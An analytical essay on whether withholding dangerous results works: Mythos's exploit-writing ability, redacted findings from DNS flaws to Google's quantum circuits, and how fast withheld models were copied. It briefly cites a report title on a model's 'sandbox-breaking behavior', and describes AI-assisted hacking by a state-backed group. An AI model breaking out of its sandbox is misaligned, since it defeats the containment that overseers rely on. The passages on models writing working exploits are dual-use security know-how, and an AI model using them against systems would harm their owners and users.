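In June the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer public model, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

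Epoch found two reasons why some people had mistakenly concluded that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equal. Anthropic had let some testers use an early version of Mythos that was considerably weaker than the one it gave to its partners in April, and GPT-5.5 had roughly matched that early version. Several of the tests had also become too easy to show how much better one model was, because both scored close to the maximum. On one of the harder tests, a simulated attack on a network by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed every step in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had ever done.

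Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their average for 2025, and in May 262 per cent more. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching in those months, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos gave the volunteers who maintain curl, a program for transferring data, one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. This may have been because other AI tools had already searched curl and left few flaws to find.

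OpenAI offered its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after the Mythos announcement, according to Tech Brew (2026). A week is too short to design and train such a model, so OpenAI must have been working on it already, though Anthropic's announcement may have influenced when OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI had classed a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February, two months before Anthropic officially announced Mythos.

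If Epoch's trend had continued, other developers would have reached the level of Mythos Preview through ordinary progress around November 2026, with a wider interval of July 2026 to May 2027. By November, Anthropic's general-purpose model, Opus 5.5, was close to Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos Preview, at rediscovering known flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and that Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards switched off. The figures come from Anthropic, and some of the published flaws may have appeared in the models' training text.

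### What the announcement changed

In April, laboratories deciding whether to build something like Mythos learned that a model could write exploits reliably. Experts had more reason to doubt this than to doubt that a model could find flaws, since Opus 4.6 had been very bad at writing exploits only a month earlier. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. This was probably more useful to rivals, since it meant that they needed no special training to produce the same ability. But the large developers were already competing to improve at coding and would have continued if Anthropic had said nothing, so the announcement only confirmed their existing plans.

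Withholding Mythos did make it harder for rivals to use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic was still trying in November to stop people from doing this illicitly with Claude. If it had put Mythos on general sale in April, anyone with an account could have collected the model's answers, but instead they first needed a way into one of the partner organisations.

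Attackers of moderate skill learned more than the laboratories did. They read that an ordinary instruction, repeated across many files, could turn up serious flaws, and AISLE and Vidoc then told them they could try this with models already on sale. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. But the idea of hacking with a language model was not new. Before the announcement, Anthropic had caught a group backed by the Chinese state using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, as Nolan reported. The news may have led some less well-informed criminals to try it, but nobody knows how many.

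AISLE and Vidoc would have had no reason to run these tests without the announcement. Vidoc wrote that it was disputing Anthropic's case for restricting access, much as the Brown students set out to challenge OpenAI's policy on GPT-2. The students released a working model, while the security companies produced descriptions of flaws that Anthropic had already published and the developers had already repaired. Anthropic's refusal to release the model therefore led others to imitate its work without giving anyone a new way to break into a computer.

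Anthropic could perhaps have kept lending Mythos to its partners quietly. Some had used it for weeks before 7 April, and the March leak came from Anthropic's own publishing system. But secrecy would have been much harder to maintain at Glasswing's scale. Firefox's users would have noticed 271 security fixes, and volunteers who maintain free software would have wanted to know who was sending them so many accurate reports. Each new partner would also have increased the risk of another break-in, with or without a public announcement, because it brought its own employees and contractors.

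## When only the details of a finding are removed, do others fill them in?

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it withheld the details of nearly all the software flaws the model had found. Redacting details usually leaves a smaller gap than withholding a model, since one clever person might guess a missing detail in an afternoon. In the formula for access, redacting easily guessed details was the only choice that gave more people access than full release. It therefore matters how often outsiders fill the gap and how long they take.

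| Finding | What the finders kept back | How openly | Did outsiders supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the internet's address system (2008) | How the flaw worked | Public announcement and a request not to speculate | Yes, after 13 days |
| Contagious bird flu (2011) | Details needed to repeat the work, for a few months | Public request from a US government board | No need, since journals printed the papers in 2012 |
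| New botulinum toxin (2013) | The gene sequence | Stated in the papers | Nobody guessed it, but other laboratories obtained samples |
| Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model (2022) | The molecules | Stated in the paper | Not publicly, as far as is known |
| AI-designed proteins and DNA screening (2025) | Sensitive data and code | Stated in the paper | Approved applicants can get it |
| Google Project Zero's bug reports (since 2025) | Everything but the product, the recipient and the dates | Public list | No known case |
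| Google's quantum circuits (2026) | The circuits | Paper, blog post and press coverage | Yes, after two months |
| Anthropic's bug reports (2026) | The reports | Public list of codes | No known case |

### A flaw guessed in thirteen days

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to turn website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people to a false copy of their bank's site. Kaminsky worked in secret with the main suppliers of DNS software, and on 8 July they released their fixes together. He said the flaw was serious and promised to explain it at a conference in August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then, so that companies had time to install the fixes.

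On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher who wrote as Halvar Flake, published a guess at the flaw on his blog. He thought that a ban on speculation gave people false comfort, since a determined attacker would work the flaw out anyway. His guess was essentially right. A security company that already knew the details then posted a full explanation, which others copied before the company could take it down. Programmers released working attack code two days later.

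Kaminsky had told many skilled people that there was an important flaw without telling them what it was. The fix unavoidably gave them a clue, because anyone could compare the new software with the old version and see which part had changed. He could hardly have kept quiet, since network operators won't hurry to install a fix unless somebody tells them it is urgent. Withholding the details gave those operators thirteen more days than full publication on 8 July would have. We can't tell how long the details would have stayed secret if the companies had released the fixes without comment, but some experts would have studied the fixes anyway.

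### Google's missing quantum circuits

Most cryptocurrencies depend on elliptic curve cryptography, which lets a coin's owner sign transactions with signatures that nobody else can forge. A large enough quantum computer could forge them, but nobody has built one anywhere near that size. Researchers estimate the size needed by designing the circuit, which is the full sequence of operations the computer would run. They then count the qubits, which serve as the computer's memory, and the Toffoli gates, which are the slow, resource-intensive operations.

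At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, which gave much lower estimates than any before of the quantum computer needed to break a key. They had two circuits, one using at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could break a key in around nine minutes. They did not publish the circuits, although Google's researchers had always published such work before.

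Google's researchers feared that an adversary could use a detailed blueprint. But they also thought that cryptocurrency users who overestimated the resources needed for an attack would put off the long job of changing their cryptography, so they published the resource estimate and withheld the method. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had discussed the matter with the US government, and urged other research teams to do the same.

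An unsupported claim of this kind could frighten investors whether or not it was true, so Google backed it with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Google used one to show that it had a circuit of a given size that could add two points on the elliptic curve, the step that requires most of the computation. It wrote a program that ran the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. Anyone could then verify that the program had run and accepted the circuit. The program derived the inputs from the circuit, so Google could not simply pick easy ones.

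Coverage quickly focused on Google's refusal to publish. Okoth (2026) reported it to cryptocurrency investors on 31 March in *Google Builds a Quantum Attack on Crypto Encryption, But Won't Publish It*, though Google had built nothing that could attack anyone. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing researcher who had heard about the refusal in advance, compared it to the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's decision not to publish their 1940 calculation of how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed. The comparison is imperfect because Frisch and Peierls kept the number itself secret, while Google announced its number and so told everyone who could design circuits what was achievable.

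### A forged proof and a genuine copy

The first outsiders to beat Google's figures did so by exploiting bugs in its software, as a demonstration. On 17 April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described a proof, accepted by Google's own software, of a circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan, who works for the security company, had found that Google's program did not check some of its input, which let him disguise these gates so that they weren't counted. A second bug let him reset qubits in a way that no real quantum computer could.

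Google had already patched the program. Babbush and colleagues had posted a corrected version on 15 April, and Trail of Bits confirmed that the bugs did not affect the scientific claims. But for about two weeks, the proof had been weaker evidence than it appeared. Trail of Bits said that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. The proof also left defenders without the technical detail they would eventually get under an ordinary embargo, in which the finder publishes everything after a fix.

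Ryan also showed how much others can infer from a performance figure. He knew from earlier research which step normally used the most qubits, and that the usual way of making it reversible added about 512 more. Google's total was too low for that, so its circuit must have avoided the extra qubits. He could not say how, but a specialist would know where to start looking.

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026), a specialist at a French research institute, published an answer in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Its circuits needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He released all of his code, so anyone could now inspect a circuit with similar qubit and gate counts. This settled the doubts raised by Ryan's forgery far better than a patched proof could.

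Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explained that the zero-knowledge proof had been a compromise after colleagues questioned whether he should publish, and that his team had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before announcing the proof, the team had published a paper on a different problem that explained the new multiplication method the circuits depended on. Schrottenloher read their earlier papers and, in Gidney's words, "put two and two together". Google had withheld an entire circuit, but the hardest idea in it was already in print, so there was much less left to work out than it seemed.

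### Was the Streisand effect to blame?

Gidney thinks others do fill in the details, at least in part. He argued that saying you have a solution but won't share it is a great way to draw attention, and that in a field as small as quantum computing, this could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

As a hypothetical example, if three people each have a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem within a few months, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 per cent. With 300 such people it is about 95 per cent, though newcomers would usually be less capable than the original three.

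There is some evidence that newcomers joined the work. Gidney wrote that people were creating a contest to design these circuits as a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest of this kind, where more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to reduce the product of the qubit and Toffoli gate counts. Many participants worked for blockchain companies, which don't normally design quantum circuits.

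The contest started from a score of 10.75 billion, more than three times Google's 2.99 billion (lower is better). By 26 July the best entry had reached 1.50 billion, and a later one reached 1.26 billion. The contest's task was somewhat easier than Google's because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. When Long and colleagues adapted the best July circuit to the real attack, its score rose to about 1.96 billion, still a third lower than Google's. They caution that the two teams counted resources slightly differently.

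The secrecy, which was meant to protect people, probably does not explain most of this result. Google had announced that breaking Bitcoin's cryptography would take far fewer resources than previously thought. Blockchain companies would have taken an interest in that even if Google had published every detail, and the contestants could then have started from Google's circuits instead of a much worse one. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest cryptocurrencies, was an author of both papers, so the people behind the contest hardly needed news coverage to learn about the subject.

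Schrottenloher's work is easier to attribute to the refusal. Google had not revealed its circuits, and he presented his own as matching its result. He said he was following the earlier custom of making such work fully reproducible. If Google had published its circuits, he would have had no reason to rebuild them, though he might have improved them. His motive was similar to that of the students who copied GPT-2 to make a point about openness.

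Google delayed access to the method by about two months compared with publishing in March. The method probably still came out sooner than if Google had said nothing, though Gidney had wanted to publish it eventually. The timing has not let anyone steal a coin, because an attacker would still need a quantum computer that could run it. Google meant to keep the method secret for the years until such a machine might exist, so a two-month delay was of almost no use.

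Gidney gave two other objections. Merely knowing that a solution exists can help somebody find it. A zero-knowledge proof also identifies who holds the secret, so a criminal knows whom to threaten. The second danger would matter much more for a result somebody could use immediately.

### Redacted papers in biology and chemistry

The best-known redaction in the life sciences lasted only a few months. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. The virus often kills people who catch it but rarely spreads between them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

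In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions of two papers on bird flu viruses altered to spread between ferrets, but not the details that would let others repeat the work. Lewis and colleagues describe the advice simply as not to publish. In March 2012 the board reversed its position after seeing revised versions, and the journals had published both papers in full by the end of June, so others never had to fill in the details. Two laboratories had separately produced such a virus before the board intervened, so the few expert groups that could do this work probably did not need the details. Redaction could only have hindered people with less skill.

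The argument over the papers made them famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to publish something draws attention to it, shows bad actors which methods experts consider dangerous, and encourages people who want notoriety or citations. They think it is too late to start managing a hazard when a paper is ready to print. Fouchier, for example, had already announced his result at a conference when the board tried to control it.

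In a quieter case in 2013, two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, and their authors asked the journal to let them withhold the genetic sequence that encodes it. The journal agreed because no antitoxin existed for the new toxin. Nobody is known to have guessed the sequence, which is unsurprising because it is long and an outsider cannot deduce it from a description of what the toxin does.

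Withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment, which worries Lewis and colleagues. When the original team eventually shared the bacteria with other laboratories, those laboratories' tests contradicted the earlier reports about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it. The redaction had therefore made it harder for other scientists to correct a finding that was partly wrong.

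In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had changed a drug-design model to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers withheld the molecules but described the experiment as a warning to their profession. No replacement list has become widely known. An outsider with the right skills could perhaps produce one, since the researchers did not consider their model unusual and any long list of dangerous molecules would make the same point. Somebody would still have to make the molecules and find out whether they did what the model predicted.

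Companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous genes. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. Before publishing, they helped the software's suppliers improve it. They placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science instead of deleting them. This non-profit organisation checks who is asking and why before it grants access.

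This arrangement, called managed access, is meant to avoid the problem with the botulinum sequence, where defenders lost access too. A biosecurity specialist interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* complained that governments withhold some dangerous DNA sequences even from the people who check DNA orders, and called this "probably the number one argument against information hazards". If defenders can apply for the missing part, they have less reason to rebuild it and publish the result. Managed access depends on reviewers recognising false applicants. A researcher who had copied GPT-2 checked applicants by searching for their names on Google, and a non-profit set up to do this ought to do better.

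Outsiders also fill such gaps without meaning harm. Another specialist in the same collection said it irritates him when colleagues find a worrying paper and write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it. He would rather they left readers to work that out themselves.

### Announcing a bug and almost nothing else

Attackers respond faster in computer security than in biology, and leave more traces. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, normally gives a supplier 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If the fix is ready in time, users get another 30 days to install it. On 29 July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would also publish the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself.

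Willis wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may fix its software long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers, and with the notice those phone makers can now see that something is coming. He accepted that the trial might draw more attention to unfixed flaws but denied that it would help attackers, because the team would not release any information that materially assisted discovery.

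That seems right for large products. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the product affected by a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 as "macOS Frameworks". An attacker who reads this learns only that a very large body of code contains a flaw, which he would have assumed anyway. But in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that a small open-source project might make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security. Because such projects publish every change, an attacker who knew that a fix was due could soon identify it and try to attack users before they installed it.

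So the same few words can leave others with a great deal to work out or very little, depending on the product. Giving small projects a vaguer entry, or none until the fix had reached their users, would remove most of the commenter's objection.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier liked the pressure on suppliers but thought that announcing a flaw without saying how serious it was could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products. A reader replied that about half of the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products.

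Google was still updating the list on 3 November 2026, fifteen months after the trial began, so it presumably has not seen enough harm to stop. This is only weak evidence that the list does little harm, because an attacker who found it useful would have no reason to say so.

### What a hash proves

Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem with Mythos, since it wanted credit for flaws it could not yet describe. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of unreleased documents about the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly work out the document from the code or find another document that produces the same code. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it. Readers could then compute the hash themselves and confirm that Anthropic had held that exact document in April.

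Carlini and colleagues admitted that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could be empty. That makes it much weaker than Google's zero-knowledge proof, which immediately showed that the circuits worked. In principle, a company could use the same kind of proof to show that a piece of software has a flaw, and Babbush and colleagues cite earlier researchers who tried this on flaws that were already public. But a company that proved it could break a particular program would also tell attackers which program to examine, whereas it could publish a hash without naming the program.

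The 15 hashes in April came with labels, such as a smartphone lock screen or a cryptography library. Anthropic now reveals less at first. On its disclosure dashboard, which covers findings up to 2 November 2026, a new entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity once it has sent the report, and names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. It promises in *About this dashboard* never to remove a hash, so it cannot quietly drop findings that turn out to be embarrassing.

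Publishing a hash of a hidden file keeps the file secret only if its contents are hard to guess. Anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches, so if the file held one name from a list of a thousand, someone could find it by trying all thousand. A long bug report is safe because an outsider would have to reproduce it word for word.

Hashes of successful findings also cannot show how often Mythos was wrong. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complains that the public saw "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and did not learn how often the model had reported flaws in sound code. Outsiders who tested other models on Anthropic's findings used flaws that the company had already described in full, and nobody is known to have identified a flaw from its hash.

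### Why some gaps close and others don't

The DNS flaw and the botulinum sequence would each fit on a page or two. An expert could work out the flaw from the published fixes, but only somebody with the bacteria could read the sequence. Google's circuits were much longer than either, but an outsider didn't need to reproduce them exactly, because any circuit that needed about the same resources would do. How hard a gap is to fill therefore depends less on the number of words removed than on how many different answers would work and how many of the ideas behind them are already in print.

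It also matters whether people can easily check their guesses. Dullien's readers could test his explanation of the DNS flaw on a computer they owned. Schrottenloher could simulate his circuits on ordinary machines, and the contest's participants could use its scoring program to see within each attempt whether they had improved. A biologist would need a specialised laboratory to test a guess about a virus, and for nearly everyone, getting access to one would be a greater obstacle than the redaction.

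Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking about who the likely attackers are before deciding what to share. If they are few and highly skilled, an easily discovered detail can be published, since they will find it themselves and defenders need it. If they are many and unskilled, lacking that detail may be the one obstacle most of them could not overcome. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours argued that saying something is theoretically possible gives experts no new information and that novices can't act on it. Another worried that acknowledging that something is possible can itself reveal the most dangerous information, as it did with the atomic bomb.

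The first of these arguments holds only while novices have to fill the gap themselves. After the DNS announcement, unskilled attackers could wait for an expert to publish the answer, which took two weeks. Redaction is most likely to fail where experts have a habit of publishing and a motive to do so. Both are common in computer security and in quantum computing, whose researchers were used to seeing one another's circuits.

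AI models let more people fill in missing details. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos, given only the public identifier of a repaired flaw and the change that repaired it, wrote a working attack by itself, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Most of the contestants who beat Google's score used AI agents that anyone can buy. Details that only a few dozen specialists could have worked out in 2008 may now be within reach of anyone who can describe the problem to a model and check its answer. A developer that bases the length of an embargo on how long past secrets lasted will therefore probably make it too long.

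## Would others have copied withheld models without a public warning?

Developers have withheld many models without publicly warning of danger, and other people have copied several of them too. These cases give a rough idea of how much copying GPT-2 would have attracted if OpenAI had said less about misuse. The table compares seven of them with GPT-2. An open model here is one whose weights anyone can download. The interval runs from the developer's announcement to the first open model of roughly similar ability, whoever made it.

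| Withheld | Announced | Reason for holding it back | Comparable open model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Misuse | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Pluribus (Facebook) | July 2019 | Cheating at online poker | None known | None known |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | Safety and bias | BlenderBot, April 2020 | 3 months |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | Risks of machine-written text, according to a member of OpenAI | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 24 months |
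| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Revenue, the difficulty of running it, and misuse | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| DALL-E (OpenAI) | January 2021 | None given, though OpenAI planned to study its social effects | DALL-E Mini, July 2021 (much weaker); Stable Diffusion, August 2022 (stronger) | 6 to 19 months |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | Protecting a drug-discovery business | Chai-1, September 2024; Boltz-1, November 2024 | 4 to 6 months |
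| o1's hidden reasoning (OpenAI) | September 2024 | User experience, competition and monitoring | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Some of these developers did mention risk, but only in passing. Apart from GPT-2, only Pluribus got a headline about its dangers.

### GPT-3 and the long wait for a copy

OpenAI tried to publish GPT-3 in a way that nobody would find exciting. The staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron told him that OpenAI delayed the paper by some months and then released "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis. The paper did not highlight samples of the model's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post with it.

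GPT-3 drew little public attention for about two months after OpenAI announced it. Shevlane collected tweets from 12 to 22 July 2020 and found that mentions of GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. Google searches peaked the same month. OpenAI had begun letting selected customers use the model over the internet in June, and the most popular tweets came from early users who showed it writing working software. Shevlane cautions that his collection of tweets may be incomplete, but the timing suggests that interest in GPT-3 rose because people could use it, whereas much of the interest in GPT-2 came from OpenAI's refusal to release the full model.

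The dull paper still included its most useful finding, that making a model much larger gave it new abilities. Connor Leahy, the student who had tried to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that serious researchers had until then thought scaling up was silly. He called OpenAI's publication potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever." A developer can therefore show rivals that something is possible without any press coverage.

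By early 2022, Cohere in Canada and AI21 in Israel were selling access to models similar to OpenAI's. Microsoft and NVIDIA, DeepMind, Huawei and a South Korean company had built others for research, which Shevlane found they had kept private. Cohere and AI21 also copied OpenAI's rules for customers. Shevlane found places in AI21's terms of use where AI21's name linked to OpenAI's charter, presumably because somebody had worked from OpenAI's text.

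People who wanted to give a copy away had a much harder time. Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group, in 2020. He had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, but he thought researchers without much money needed to study GPT-3 closely before later versions became risky. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3 was about nine times the size of the larger of these.

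Leahy blamed the delay mostly on computing. Google's free programme, which had been enough for GPT-2, could not lend EleutherAI enough chips for long enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a Bitcoin-mining company that was moving into renting out computers, offered to buy the machines EleutherAI said a large model needed. The group could train its model on them and release it for free. A worldwide chip shortage then held up the machines. A model the size of GPT-3 was also too big for one chip, so the group had to split it across many. Leahy thought this took five to ten good engineers and said he could not have done it alone.

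In July 2022, BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. The researchers wanted a large model that scientists could examine freely, and they trained it on a French public supercomputer with computing time worth about €3 million. Meta had offered a model of the same size to approved researchers in May. Both models were somewhat worse than GPT-3 on many tests, so 25 months may understate how long the public took to catch up.

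Even then, few people could run such a model. Leahy estimated that the hardware for GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and users had already complained to EleutherAI that they couldn't use a model a fraction of that size. OpenAI offered cheap access through its computers, which must have reduced demand for a copy.

### DALL-E, AlphaFold 3 and o1

OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that drew pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021 but did not release it. In July, machine-learning engineer Boris Dayma and some volunteers built a small imitation called DALL-E Mini at an event run by Hugging Face, using chips that Google lent. They wanted an open model that could do what OpenAI had shown. DALL-E Mini had about 0.4 billion parameters, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion, and its pictures were crude.

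Most of the public first heard of DALL-E Mini in June 2022, when people began sharing its odder pictures. Dayma renamed it Craiyon that month at OpenAI's request. By then OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, a much better model, and was admitting users slowly from a waiting list to limit misuse. The start-up Stability AI backed a rival, Stable Diffusion, and released its weights in August, less than five months after the DALL-E 2 announcement. Its founder put the computing cost at $600,000. The interval was shorter than for the first DALL-E, which had come with a less clear warning. This is weak evidence that the clearer warning sped up copying, because researchers had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before that warning existed.

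AlphaFold 3 shows that refusing to release a model's code can provoke copies even when the refusal has nothing to do with danger. The model predicts the shapes that proteins take when they join with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without publishing the code. Instead, they offered a free website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. DeepMind said it had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's drug-discovery business. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest because *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. Within days, DeepMind promised to release it for academic use.

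Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September. DeepMind kept its promise in November, but still barred commercial use and gave the weights only to academics who applied. A week later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which anybody could use for any purpose. Drug companies had a reason to want an alternative because they could not use DeepMind's version.

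Some years before AlphaFold 3, an OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin contrasted GPT-3, which was protected from copying mainly by the cost of computing, with DeepMind's earlier AlphaFold, which owed more to "algorithmic secret sauce". DeepMind had published most of AlphaFold 3's method in a long technical description. The computing probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which a well-funded start-up or university group could afford, so neither obstacle prevented copying for long.

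OpenAI did sell o1, but it showed customers only a summary of the long passage of reasoning that the model writes before answering a question. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of trouble. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published the weights and the method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual programming tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though by its measure R1 had not fully caught up.

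DeepSeek did not need o1's hidden text to train a model that reasons at length. It rewarded its own model for correct answers to problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek denied copying their reasoning. Either way, o1's published scores had shown every laboratory that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

DeepSeek later said that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of nearly $6 million for the base model. These figures exclude staff, experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a newsletter's finding that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. That fraction is close to the ratio between the two companies' prices, and OpenAI has never published o1's training cost.

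### Three models that nobody made a fuss about

Shevlane names several models that large companies quietly withheld because of risk. He could not interview the people who made them, so his account of their reasons relies on published statements and OpenAI's staff.

Google's Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, is his earliest example from 2020. Google wrote that it was still assessing the risks and might publish the weights in the coming months. Hardly anybody demanded them, but Facebook released an open chatbot, BlenderBot, three months after Meena's announcement. Facebook's researchers compared the two using conversations that Google had published, and reported that people preferred BlenderBot. Three months is too short to start from nothing, so they had probably been working on it already. Google's caution made little difference to whether the public got a chatbot of this kind,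 and a louder warning would not have changed that.

Microsoft published DialoGPT, another chatbot, in 2019 but left out a small piece of code needed to produce replies. This was hardly an obstacle, because outsiders wrote substitutes and one of Microsoft's own researchers linked to them from the project's page.

Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, was the largest language model yet announced when Microsoft described it in February 2020. Nobody seems to have set out to copy it. GPT-3 appeared three months later and was ten times larger, so anyone able to build a model like Turing-NLG had a better model to copy. EleutherAI released the first open model of Turing-NLG's size two years after Microsoft's announcement, while trying to reproduce GPT-3.

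Facebook's Pluribus program beat professional poker players at six-player tables, and its researchers reported that training it would cost about $150 on rented computers. They published a description of the method but not the program, and the press said it could ruin online poker. Hobbyists have posted attempts to copy it, but nobody is known to have published a version that plays as well against professionals. This suggests that a public warning and a low training cost are not enough to bring about a successful copy.

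Somebody may still have copied it privately. Anyone who built a program to win money at online poker would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would help opponents and alert the poker sites. The table counts copies that people gave away, so it would miss the copies that Facebook was worried about. In contrast, many people who copied GPT-2 or AlphaFold 3 wanted credit for their work.

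### How long it takes open models to catch up anyway

Several companies, most of them Chinese, now routinely publish the weights of strong general-purpose models. Their releases give a baseline for how long open models take to reach a new level of capability when no particular refusal to release a model has prompted the work.

Epoch AI estimates that, between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It scores models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it found how long ago the best closed model had last scored no better than that day's best open model, allowing for error in the scores. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). The average lag would be six months if Epoch counted an open model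 as having caught up only when its estimated score was higher.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune more heavily for public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside suppliers, whose versions may work less well than the originals, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

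*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use, at about $6 a task compared with $15.

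AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the leap made by Claude Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model wrote complete exploits for part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On Epoch's broader measure of hacking ability, published in October, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

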